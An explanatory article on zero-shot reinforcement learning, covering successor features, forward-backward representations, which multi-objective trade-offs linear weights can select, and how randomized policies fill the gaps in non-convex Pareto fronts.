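# Non-convex trade-offs and risk preferences in agents pretrained on expected returns

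## What does an agent trained without a reward give its later user?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number given at each step, and a designer normally fixes the rule for it before training, so a new rule requires new training. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, as described in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022), the aim is for the agent to first compute a compact summary of its environment from experience that contains no rewards. When someone later specifies a reward, the agent should be able to use that summary to produce a good way of behaving at once, by elementary computations and without further learning or planning.

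Most of this work uses successor features or the forward-backward method. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) ranks them as the most successful approaches of their time, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) traces the development from successor features to the forward-backward method and then to controllers for humanoid robots. Large pretrained agents of this kind are now called behavioral foundation models. Users give the agent a list of numbers that encodes what they want, and the agent produces a behavior without further training. A few definitions determine what such a list can express.

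### States, policies and returns

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

(S, A, P, γ), where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The word "Markov" signals that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state:

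π(a | s).

Discounting makes later rewards count for less:

a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value.

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The return is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent collects in one run, where r(s) is the reward for being in state s:

G = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

The return is random whenever the environment or the policy is. Two runs of the same policy from the same state can end very differently. The expected return, or value, is the average over all possible runs:

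V = E[G | π], and Q(s, a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π].

The second form, the Q-function, gives the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π from then on. It is more useful than the first form for choosing actions because the agent can use it to compare them. If an agent has the Q-function of its current policy and switches in every state to the action with the highest Q, its expected return never falls. This is called acting greedily, and a policy that is already greedy with respect to its own Q-function is optimal.

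### Predicting the future before the reward is known

A value mixes two kinds of knowledge, where the policy leads and how good it is to be there. Only the latter needs a reward. The successor measure isolates the former. It is the discounted share of time that a policy is expected to spend in each state x:

M(s, a; x) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = x | s, a, π).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. With γ = 0.9, an agent that spends one step in a hallway and then stays in the kitchen for ever has a share of 0.1 in the hallway and 0.9 in the kitchen. The Q-function for any reward is then a sum over states:

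Q(s, a) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σₓ M(s, a; x) r(x).

The main consequence, as Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, is that anyone who has learned M for a policy can evaluate that policy on a reward nobody had thought of during training. Many researchers omit the factor 1 − γ, which scales all values equally and so never changes which policy is best.

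A large environment has too many states to store a number for each one. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) replaces the states with a modest number of features. A feature vector φ(s) lists d measurable properties of a state, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)·w. (In the paper's version, the features can depend on the whole transition from one state to the next.) The weights w can represent changing tastes, such as those of an animal that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty, or the prices of goods that a factory makes on a stable production line. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes each entry of w as a "preference" for the corresponding feature.

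The derivation takes one line:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)·w] = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]·w = ψ(s, a)·w.

The weights are the same at every step and in every run, so they factor out of the sum and the expectation. This leaves ψ, the vector of successor features, which contains the expected discounted sum of each feature under the policy. With ψ averaged over starting states, the value of the whole policy is V = ψ·w. The agent can learn ψ before it has any w, because ψ obeys the same kind of recursion as an ordinary value function, with features in place of rewards: ψ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ E[ψ(s′, a′)]. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore learn ψ.

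The successor features ψ can be computed from the successor measure M by summing φ(x) over states, weighted by M, and dividing by 1 − γ. If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, ψ is the successor measure without its normalizing factor.

### Choosing among stored policies

So far the agent can only evaluate. To act well under new weights it needs a way to choose, and Barreto and colleagues supplied one under the name of generalized policy improvement. Suppose the agent has stored several policies π₁, …, πₙ with their successor features. When w arrives, it computes Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a)·w for every stored policy and every action in the present state, and takes the action with the highest number:

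π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w.

The agent repeats this comparison in each state. Suppose it is at a crossroads and can go left and follow a policy for finding food, with expected returns ψ = (6, 1) in food and water, or go right and follow a policy for finding water, with ψ = (2, 7). With weights w = (1, 0.5), the two options are worth 6.5 and 5.5, so it goes left. With w = (0.5, 1), they are worth 4 and 8, so it goes right. A few steps later the comparison may favor the other policy, so the resulting behavior can differ from every policy the agent stored.

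The theorem behind the method guarantees that this combined policy does at least as well, from every state, as the best of the stored ones. If the stored Q-functions are off by at most ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). The combined policy can be strictly better than every stored policy when different ones are best in different states, but it may not be optimal. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) worked out which policies the agent has to store to make the combined policy optimal for any reward that is exactly a weighted sum of the features.

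A later variant replaces the finite set of policies with a continuous family. One network learns ψ(s, a, z) for every task vector z, and the policy for z takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z. Given a reward, the agent uses linear regression to find the z whose weighted sum of features is closest to the reward over the states in its data. Touati and colleagues explain that the resulting policy is optimal if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features and the training was exact.

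The rewards such an agent can handle then depend on its features. Barreto and colleagues note that the linear form excludes no reward in principle, since the reward may itself be one of the features. This helps little when the features must be chosen before the reward is known. For example, the task of reaching a goal state g can be written as an indicator reward, 1 in g and 0 everywhere else. The expected return is then the expected discounted time in g, so goal-reaching is an ordinary case of the weighted sum. The obvious choice is one feature per possible goal, but a continuous space has infinitely many goals. Sometimes a few features are enough. Touati and colleagues show that on a ring of n states, an agent can reach any state using only the sine and cosine of the position as features. Regressing the indicator reward on these two features gives a smooth reward that peaks at the goal,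 so the agent can get there by moving towards higher reward. Plain coordinates (x, y) in a maze fail at the same task, because a weighted sum of coordinates is a slope, which can't peak in the middle of a room.

### The forward-backward method

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, found a way to learn the features together with the policies. Their agent also has a family of policies, one for each task vector z of length d. It learns two functions. The forward function F(s, a, z) summarizes where policy z leads from state s and action a. The backward function B(x) summarizes the ways of arriving at x. Training pushes their product towards the successor measure, here without the factor 1 − γ:

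M(s, a; x) = F(s, a, z)·B(x), or in matrix form M = FᵀB.

Now let a reward r arrive, written as a list with one entry per state. The Q-function of any policy is Mr, and so FᵀBr. The product Br is a list of only d numbers, and the agent adopts it as its task vector:

z = Br.

In a large environment it estimates z by averaging r(x)B(x) over the states in its training data. The Q-function of policy z for this reward is therefore Fᵀz. The last ingredient is the definition of the policies themselves, each of which is greedy in Fᵀz:

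π(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z)·z.

In every state, the policy for z = Br thus takes the best action according to its own Q-function. Any policy that does this is optimal, so this one is optimal for whatever r the user chose, even though training used no reward.

For a goal state g, the indicator reward picks out a single column of B, so z = B(g). Touati and Ollivier also combined such vectors in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. They subtracted the vectors of forbidden places to make the agent avoid them on its way to a goal, and used z = B(g₁) + B(g₂) to send it to the nearer of two goals. The agent can do the second task, even though the best Q-function for reaching either goal is not the sum of the Q-functions for each, because F, and therefore the policy, changes with z.

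The guarantee assumes that the product FᵀB equals the successor measure exactly. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that this requires d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite in a continuous world. With a smaller d, there are always some rewards for which the agent's estimate of the optimal Q-function is arbitrarily wrong. In practice, a small d makes the agent imprecise, because any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with B contributes nothing to z. In one of Touati and Ollivier's mazes, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal. For finite d, the method is exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the entries of B. Touati and colleagues showed that F then consists of the successor features of a rescaled B, so the two techniques differ mainly in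 how they obtain their features.

Training is also difficult because F defines the policies, which in turn determine what F should be. Zheng and colleagues showed that the standard proof of convergence does not apply, and it is still unknown whether the practical algorithm converges. In an environment with three states, it still had visible errors after 100,000 training steps. Their simplified version learns F and B only for the policy that generated the data, then improves on that policy once. It converged in the three-state test. On larger benchmarks, it raised the average score for a simulated four-legged robot from 246 to 645, but scored slightly lower than the original on a two-legged walker (379 against 400).

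Touati and colleagues trained the forward-backward method and ten kinds of successor features on recorded data without rewards, then tested them on thirteen simulated tasks. They compared each method's score with that of a conventional algorithm trained on the same data with the rewards included. The forward-backward method reached 81% of the conventional score on average, and the best kind of successor features reached 74%. All the environments were deterministic, so the results are weak evidence about how these methods perform when chance plays a large part.

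Newer benchmarks are harder. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 40.8% for forward-backward agents on nine navigation and manipulation tasks, with 77.5% on one of the mazes and 1.9% on a task with two cubes. Part of the problem is how the reward is converted into the task vector z. Regression fits the reward across all states, so when valuable states are rare, the many worthless ones dominate the fit. Tu and colleagues adjust z so that high-reward states stand out more from low-reward ones, which raises the average to 44.8%. The adjusted z represents the user's reward better, but the agent still maximizes a weighted sum.

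The designer's choice of inputs to the backward function B further limits which rewards a later user can specify. In Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier give B only the agent's position, which makes learning easier and still allows any reward that depends on position, linear or not. In BFM-Zero, a recent controller for humanoid robots, B receives only the robot's own joints and body movements. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) notes that a reward on a door, a cube or a contact force is therefore not a function of anything B receives.

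### Several objectives at once

Better methods may reduce the limits that come from data, dimension and inputs. Other limits concern the form of the user's request and would remain even if the agent's successor features were perfect. They are easiest to see if each feature is treated as a separate objective. Alegre and colleagues showed that if the reward is a vector whose entries are the features, then the vector of expected returns is ψ, so the research on agents with several objectives applies directly.

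That research starts from a comparison that needs no weights. Assume that more of each feature is better (a cost enters with a minus sign). One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

ψᵢ ≥ ψ′ᵢ for every i, and ψᵢ > ψ′ᵢ for some i.

The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no available policy dominates. From a point on the front, the agent can gain on one objective only by losing on another. Someone who wants more of every objective has no reason to choose a point off the front, but they need some further criterion to choose among the points on it.

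A small example makes the choice concrete. A delivery robot makes one decision, among three routes, and two features count the crates of food and the crates of water that it delivers. The totals are certain, with any discounting already in them:

| Route | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

All three routes are Pareto-optimal. Switching from route A to either of the others means less food, and switching from route C means less water. Moving from route B to route A gains six crates of food but loses all four of water, while moving from B to C gains six crates of water but loses all four of food. A fourth route with totals (3, 4) would not be Pareto-optimal, since route B has the same amount of water and more food.

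A user who sends w = (0.7, 0.3) gets the values 7, 4 and 3, and the robot takes route A. By stating the request as weights, the user accepts that the tenth crate of food is worth exactly as much as the first, and that enough food makes up for any lack of water. Someone who supplies a village that needs both may instead judge a route by whichever total is smaller. That rule gives the routes 0, 4 and 0 and puts route B first, but it is not a weighted sum. Weights can select only the outcomes that are best for at least one w, a part of the Pareto front called the convex coverage set. The forward-backward method has the same restriction, even though it accepts any reward function over states. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because the objective is always linear in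 the successor measure when ordinary rewards are used. The user can assign any reward to each state, but the agent adds up those rewards in proportion to the time it expects to spend in each state.

The user has also accepted that only averages matter. Suppose route B were unreliable, and the robot delivered (8, 8) on half of its runs and nothing on the rest. The route's successor features would still be (4, 4), so the agent would value it the same as the safe route for every w. A user who especially wants to avoid empty deliveries might prefer a risk measure, such as the average over the worst tenth of runs, but the agent cannot apply one because ψ does not record individual runs.

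## Which trade-offs can a set of weights select?

No sensible weights make the delivery robot take route B, even if the route reliably delivers its four crates of food and four of water. Doubling both weights doubles every score and changes no choice, so it is enough to consider weights that add up to one: w for food and 1 − w for water, with w between 0 and 1. The routes then score

A: 10w, B: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4, C: 10(1 − w).

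If w is at least 0.5, route A scores at least 5. If w is smaller, route C scores more than 5. Route B always scores 4, so no value of w selects it. A user who raises w from 0 to 1 gets only water until w reaches 0.5, and only food after that.

Negative weights are an exception, though not a useful one. With a weight of −1 on each kind of crate, route B scores −8 and the other two routes each score −10, so the robot takes route B. But those weights describe someone who wants as few crates as possible and would prefer an empty trip to any of the three routes.

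### The supporting line

A graph with food on the horizontal axis and water on the vertical axis shows the same result. All outcomes with the same score c lie on a straight line, w₁x + w₂y = c. The weights set the line's slope, and a higher score moves it outwards. The best outcome for given weights is the last achievable one the line touches as it moves outwards. In that position it is called a supporting line, because it touches the set of achievable outcomes and has the whole set on one side. Route B sits in a dent between A and C, so the supporting line always touches A or C instead.

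The general proof takes one line of algebra. Suppose that some weighted average of the outcomes of A and C, with shares λ and 1 − λ, is larger than the outcome of B on every feature. Then, for any weights that are not negative and not all zero,

w·ψ_B < λ(w·ψ_A) + (1 − λ)(w·ψ_C) ≤ max(w·ψ_A, w·ψ_C).

The last step holds because an average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one. In the example, λ = ½ gives (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both features. A robot that tossed a coin between A and C would average (5, 5), but no single run would produce that result. With three or more features, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane, and the average may combine more than two outcomes. The converse also holds for a finite set of outcomes. If no average of the others beats an outcome on every feature, some weights make that outcome best or tied for best.

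Small differences in the totals can therefore determine whether a compromise is available. If route B delivered (6, 6), the robot would take it for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. If it delivered (4.9, 4.9), the robot would never take it. At exactly (5, 5), route B would tie with both other routes at w = 0.5 and lose at every other w, so a user who wanted route B could not be sure of getting it.

Such ties matter even on fronts without dents. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) built an environment with four states and two actions in which the agent may randomize, so the Pareto front is a chain of straight edges. They used exact knowledge of the environment to compute the best policy for 100 evenly spaced weight settings, and all 100 policies were at corners of the front. Points between corners are best only at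 the one ratio of weights that gives every point on the edge the same score, so the weights cannot select one of them over another.

The outcomes that weights can reach, ties included, form the convex coverage set:

CCS = {ψ^π : for some w, ψ^π·w ≥ ψ^π′·w for every policy π′}.

For the three routes, it contains only (10, 0) and (0, 10). According to *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022), this limitation means that the agent may behave suboptimally for the given preference, may miss balanced solutions, and may change its policy drastically after a small change in the weights. All three problems occur for the village that needs both food and water. Its supplier gets ten crates of one kind at w = 0.49 and ten of the other at w = 0.51.

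### Transfer between tasks is the same problem

The convex coverage set comes from multi-objective research, but Alegre and colleagues showed that it is also the set an agent with successor features needs. With each feature treated as an objective, the set contains the ψ of every policy that is optimal for some choice of weights, and no others. A multi-objective algorithm that finds this set therefore also finds the policies to store for transfer.

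*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the connection in the opposite direction, applying the forward-backward method to problems with several objectives. It too focuses on linear weights.

### Finding the policies to store

Training a policy for every possible w is impossible, since there are infinitely many. The algorithm of Alegre and colleagues, SFOLS (Successor Features Optimistic Linear Support), picks out a finite number of weight settings that suffice. It relies on the shape of the value that the agent can already achieve by using its best stored policy:

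v(w) = maxᵢ ψᵢ·w.

With two features, the value of each stored policy is a straight line in the graph of v against w, and v is the highest of these lines at each w. The graph has kinks at the weights where the best stored policy changes. These corner weights are the only ones worth training on next. Between two kinks, v is straight, while the value of the truly optimal policy is convex because it is also a maximum of straight lines. The gap between them is therefore convex, so it is largest at one of the two kinks. Cheng proved in 1988 that the largest gap is at a corner weight for any number of features.

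The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Put the extreme weights, with 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, in a queue with top priority.
2. Take the weights with the highest priority, train a policy for them with any reinforcement learning method, and compute its ψ.
3. If this ψ is new, store the policy, delete from the queue any weights at which it beats the stored policies, and add the corner weights that it creates.
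4. Stop when the queue is empty.

The priority of a corner weight is the largest improvement that could still be possible there. No outcome can score more at weights already trained than the optimal policy found for them, which gives an upper bound on the score at any other weights:

v̄(w) = max ψ·w, subject to ψ·w′ ≤ v(w′) for every w′ already trained.

The priority, v̄(w) − v(w), affects only the order of training, since the algorithm eventually processes every corner that remains in the queue.

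For the delivery robot, training at the extreme weights produces routes A and C. Their lines cross at w = 0.5, where both score 5. The only limit known so far is that no route delivers more than ten crates of either kind, so the upper bound is 10 and the priority is 5. Training at w = 0.5 then produces A or C again. The queue is now empty, so the algorithm correctly stops without storing route B.

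If route B delivered (7, 7) instead, training at w = 0.5 would find it. Adding this policy would create new corners at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, each with a value of 7 and an upper bound of 8.2. Training at those two weights would find nothing new, and the algorithm would stop after five rounds with three policies.

If every round of training finds an optimal policy, SFOLS ends after a finite number of rounds with the complete convex coverage set. If the policies are only within ε of optimal, the final set is also within ε of optimal for every w. A designer can also stop early, once no priority exceeds a chosen tolerance. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the size of the set plus the number of corner weights, which grows exponentially with the number of features. With one feature per state, as in the successor measure, SFOLS quickly becomes impractical.

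Alegre and colleagues tested SFOLS on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard game in which a submarine looks for treasure on a small grid and pays a penalty of 1 for each step. Deeper treasures are worth more and take longer to reach. After three rounds, the agent could behave optimally for every w by combining its three stored policies with generalized policy improvement. Without combining policies, it needed thirteen rounds to cover all ten treasures. However, the treasure values in this version of the game put all ten treasures on the convex coverage set, so the test could not show which trade-offs weights leave out. On a simulated robot arm with four targets, SFOLS solved the problem in five rounds, while rival methods had not matched it after three times as many.

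### What "optimal for any new task" covers

According to the paper's abstract, behavior is optimal without further training samples for "any new linearly-expressible tasks", meaning tasks whose rewards are exact weighted sums of the features. The environment, the distribution of starting states and the discount factor must stay the same. "Optimal" means the highest expected return, averaged over starting states. The theorem follows quickly from the guarantee for generalized policy improvement, because a complete set always contains an optimal policy for w.

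The theory also assumes that the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Alegre and colleagues say this loses no generality, because rescaling a reward does not change which policy is best. This reason justifies fixing the sum of the weights but not restricting their signs. Someone who might want either more or less of a feature needs a second copy of it with the sign reversed, and each extra feature increases the computation needed to find the corner weights.

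If the set is incomplete, the agent may fall short of the optimum by up to

(2 / (1 − γ)) · φ_max · (largest distance from any w to the nearest trained weights),

where φ_max is the greatest length of a feature vector. With γ = 0.99 the first factor is 200, so the bound is informative only if the trained weights lie close together. A better bound applies if the stored policies are already known to be nearly optimal for every w.

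The guarantee covers neither the village's rule of judging a route by its smaller total nor a preference about the spread of outcomes.

Later work made the guarantee easier to obtain and extended it slightly. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) trained a second policy that chooses new weights in each state, instead of keeping the user's weights throughout a run. They proved that this agent can solve every linear task with no more stored policies than the convex coverage set contains. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the agent's advantage over SFOLS grew as the number of features rose from two to eight.

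The agent can also handle a reward that is not a weighted sum of the features if, in each state, the best policy takes the same action as some policy in the convex coverage set. In one test, it successfully collected every item of one type on a grid before touching any of the other type, but it first had to train its weight-choosing policy on the new reward, so this was not zero-shot. The theorem still does not cover route B, because the robot's only decision is at the start, where neither the policy for A nor the one for C takes that route.

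### Linear weights on a front full of dents

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025), which compares methods for multi-objective reinforcement learning, uses a version of Deep Sea Treasure with different treasure values. The front again has ten outcomes, but it curves inwards. After discounting, the extremes are a treasure of 1 with a time penalty of 1, and a treasure of 18.61 with a time penalty of 8.64. An intermediate outcome has a treasure of 6.78 and a time penalty of 7.46. On the straight line joining the extremes, a treasure of that size would have a time penalty of only about 3.5, so no weights can select this outcome. The other intermediate outcomes the paper lists also lie below the line.

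They compared three methods. Two were versions of Q-learning, which learns the Q-function by trial and error. One combined the objectives with linear weights, and the other used Chebyshev scalarization, which judges an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Each ran with 11 weight settings, in steps of 0.1, for 400,000 time steps per setting. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights. For every state and action it stores a set of outcomes that do not dominate one another, and so it learns many trade-offs in a single run. The results are averages over ten trials:

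| Method | Outcomes found, of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

Linear weights selected only the two extreme outcomes. More training or more closely spaced weights could not have added any of the listed intermediate outcomes.

Chebyshev scalarization can in principle select outcomes inside a dent in the front, but it added only one, which varied from run to run. Both weighted methods also found outcomes during training that they later lost. Shah and Jeewa suspect that the scalarization functions favor certain regions of the front. The learning rule is another likely cause. Dornheim points out that Q-learning assumes that rewards add up from one step to the next, and non-linear scores do not. There were also only eleven weight settings for ten outcomes, so nearly every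 setting had to find a different outcome to cover them all.

The failure barely lowers hypervolume, a common measure in this field. Hypervolume is the area between the outcomes found and a fixed reference point, here a treasure of 0 and a time penalty of 50. Because the reference point is so far away, the deepest treasure alone accounts for about 770 of the available 802. A method that missed eight of the ten trade-offs therefore scored 97% of the maximum.

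The second environment was Four-Room, a grid on which the agent collects three kinds of objects. The grid has too many states for Pareto Q-learning, and its true front is unknown. With 64 weight settings, linear weights found 12 outcomes and Chebyshev scalarization found 9, according to the results table (the text gives 14 and 11). Linear weights also had the higher hypervolume, 71.38 against 49. So a rule that can reach more of the front in theory may find less of it in practice, particularly where the front is not entirely concave.

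### Current methods

Linear weights remained common in 2026. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that leading deep-learning methods still reduce to weighted sums. One of these methods includes constraints, but its implementation uses them only to adjust the weights during training. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) analyzes only linear weights because they recover the whole front when it is convex.

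Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, tested what happens when it is not. In their benchmark, an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands, and the designer can shape the front by changing the objectives. They compared four methods in which a single network takes the user's weights as an input and adapts its behavior to them. Their own agent, PCPL-PPO, replaces the weighted sum with a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarization. The scores below are shares of the true front's hypervolume, averaged over five training runs:

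| Method | Problem 0: convex | Problem 1c: non-convex, two objectives | Problem 3b: non-convex, five objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD-MORL | 0.973 | 0.136 | 0.013 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 0.889 | 0.065 | 0.112 |
| Pareto Set Learning | 0.990 | 0.211 | 0.197 |
| PCPL-PPO | 1.000 | 0.282 | 0.295 |

Every method did well on the convex problem and poorly on the other two. Non-convex regions of the front explain only part of this, because these two problems also have gaps in the front and rewards that stay at zero until production passes a threshold. On Problem 1c, PCPL-PPO often put resources into an objective without producing enough to get any reward for it. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a mean of 0.282 and a standard deviation of 0.213.

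The choice of reference point matters here too, but this one heavily penalizes agents that neglect an objective entirely, whereas the one used for Deep Sea Treasure was lenient towards them. Jiang and colleagues measure hypervolume from zero on every objective, so an outcome that scores zero on any objective adds nothing. By that standard, routes A and C would have a combined hypervolume of 0, and adding route B would raise it to 16. Many of PCPL-PPO's outcomes on Problem 1c scored zero on one objective, which contributed to the low figures.

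Results on more familiar tasks are better. Kubo and colleagues compared six methods on eight tasks with discrete actions, including both versions of Deep Sea Treasure, and ranked them by hypervolume. Their own method, which also uses smoothed Chebyshev scalarization, had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 4.25 for linear weights. When they ranked the methods by average utility over a range of preferences, the two were closer, at 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping margins of error.

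## Can random choice fill the gaps?

No weights select route B, but this matters only if route B is worth having. So far the robot has had to take the same route on every run. If it can instead take route A with probability p and route C otherwise, it averages (10p, 10(1 − p)), and a fair coin toss (p = 1/2) gives a better average than route B on both features. Route B is then no longer on the Pareto front, so a user who cares only about averages loses nothing if it is never selected. A user who cares about individual runs might still want route B, because no single run of A or C is balanced.

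In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) concluded from this that if the agent may randomize, the convex coverage set is enough for every preference under which more of a feature never hurts, even a non-linear one. The rest of the Pareto front matters only when the preference is non-linear and the policies must be deterministic, leaving no action to chance.

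With a single reward, choosing randomly between two actions has no advantage, because it gives the average of their values, which cannot exceed the value of the better action. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) explains that this argument fails with several objectives because there may be no better action. The average of two outcomes can then be a new Pareto-optimal outcome that no deterministic policy achieves.

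### Why the dents disappear

The coin toss works in every environment with finitely many states and actions. The proof uses the successor measure, averaged over starting states and broken down by action as well as by state. In this form it is usually called the occupancy measure:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π).

These shares of time cannot be arbitrary, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives the resulting flow constraints, which with p₀ as the distribution of starting states read

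Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a), for every state s′.

Conversely, any non-negative μ that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of the policy that takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b). The possible occupancy measures are therefore exactly the solutions of a set of linear equations and inequalities, so they form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

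The average outcome is a linear function of μ, and linear functions map convex polytopes to convex polytopes, so the set of achievable averages is also convex. Maximizing a weighted sum over a bounded polytope is a linear program that always has a solution at a corner, so an agent maximizing a single reward never needs to randomize.

The robot has one decision, so its occupancy measure is the probabilities of taking each of the three routes. The achievable averages fill a triangle with corners (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Route B is still a corner, but it lies on the side facing the origin, so it is optimal only under negative weights.

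An agent can randomize by drawing one deterministic policy at the start and following it for the whole run, which is a mixed strategy according to *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025), or by drawing a new action at every step. Researchers have long known that averages combine linearly for mixed strategies. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the achievable averages are also convex for stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities whenever the agent visits a given state. Most modern agents learn stationary policies, and researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set of their averages was irregular.

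Every Pareto-optimal stationary policy is therefore optimal for some non-negative weights. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sharpened this result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They proved that if policies may be random, the achievable averages form a convex polytope and the policies optimal for strictly positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. If a weight is zero, the agent may also return a policy that gets less of that feature than it could without giving up any of the others. For deterministic policies, they proved only that every policy optimal for strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal. Such weights can miss some Pareto-optimal deterministic policies.

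An example by Lu and colleagues shows both halves at once. An agent starts in state 1 and, whatever it does, moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability at each step. In state 1, action a pays (1, 5) and action b pays (5, 1). In state 2, action a pays (10, 1) and action b pays (5, 2). With γ = 0.5, the expected return works out to 1.5 times the payment in state 1 plus 0.5 times the payment in state 2:

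| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Expected return | Weight on the first objective that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | (4, 8.5) | below 1/6 |
| a | a | (6.5, 8) | between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| b | a | (12.5, 2) | above 1/2 |
| b | b | (10, 2.5) | none |

No deterministic policy dominates any other, but no choice of weights selects the last one. A random policy that always takes action a in state 2, and in state 1 takes a a quarter of the time and b otherwise, averages (11, 3.5). This is better than the last policy's (10, 2.5) on both objectives.

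*Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) cites the theorem of Lu and colleagues to justify training with weighted sums alone, on the grounds that they can find the whole Pareto set. That goes beyond the theorem, which assumes finitely many actions and allows every stationary policy. The paper's simulated robots have continuous actions, and their policies draw each action from a normal distribution. Such a policy centers its actions on one point and cannot put half its probability on each of two very different movements, so the set of achievable average returns may still be non-convex.

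### Walking along the edges

In the table, each policy on the front differs from the next in only one state. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) proved in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that, for discounted returns, policies at neighboring corners of the polytope differ in only one state for all but a vanishingly small set of transition probabilities and rewards. The proof assumes that the agent has some chance of starting in each state.

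They turned this property into an algorithm for environments whose transitions and rewards are fully known:

1. Pick any positive weights and find a deterministic policy that is optimal for them. It is a corner of the front.
2. Evaluate every policy that differs from it in one state, and discard those that another of them dominates.
3. Form the convex hull of the remaining outcomes and the current one, and keep the faces touching the current corner that are optimal for some positive weights.
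4. Repeat from step 2 at each new corner of those faces, until there are none left.

With five states and five actions there are 3,125 deterministic policies, but each has only 20 neighbors to check. The number of rounds equals the number of corners on the front. Optimistic linear support, the method behind SFOLS, also finds the corners, but not which of them share a face. Finding the shared faces is easy with two objectives, since straight lines between consecutive corners complete the front, but it takes considerable work with three or more.

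Only corners that share a face are worth mixing. If route B delivered (6, 6), a coin toss between A and C would still average (5, 5), which is worse than B. The robot would have to mix A with B, or B with C.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, found the same geometry for long-run average costs, where later steps count as much as earlier ones. They also gave a formula for reaching any point on an edge. Suppose two neighboring policies differ only in state i, and spend shares ν₁ and ν₂ of their time there. To give the first policy's outcome a share b in the average, the agent should take the first policy's action in state i with probability

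α = b ν₁ / (b ν₁ + (1 − b) ν₂).

If ν₁ = 0.4, ν₂ = 0.1 and the user wants the midpoint, α is 0.8. Flipping a fair coin to choose between the two actions in state i would miss the midpoint because the actions take the agent back to that state at different rates.

Luo and Pappas also proved that, even for non-linear goals, the best outcome is a mix of at most K deterministic policies, where K is the number of objectives. This holds if the user's score always improves when one average improves and the others stay the same. The village's rule of judging by the smaller total does not quite meet this condition, because more food does not help when water is scarcer, but a mix of two routes is still best for it.

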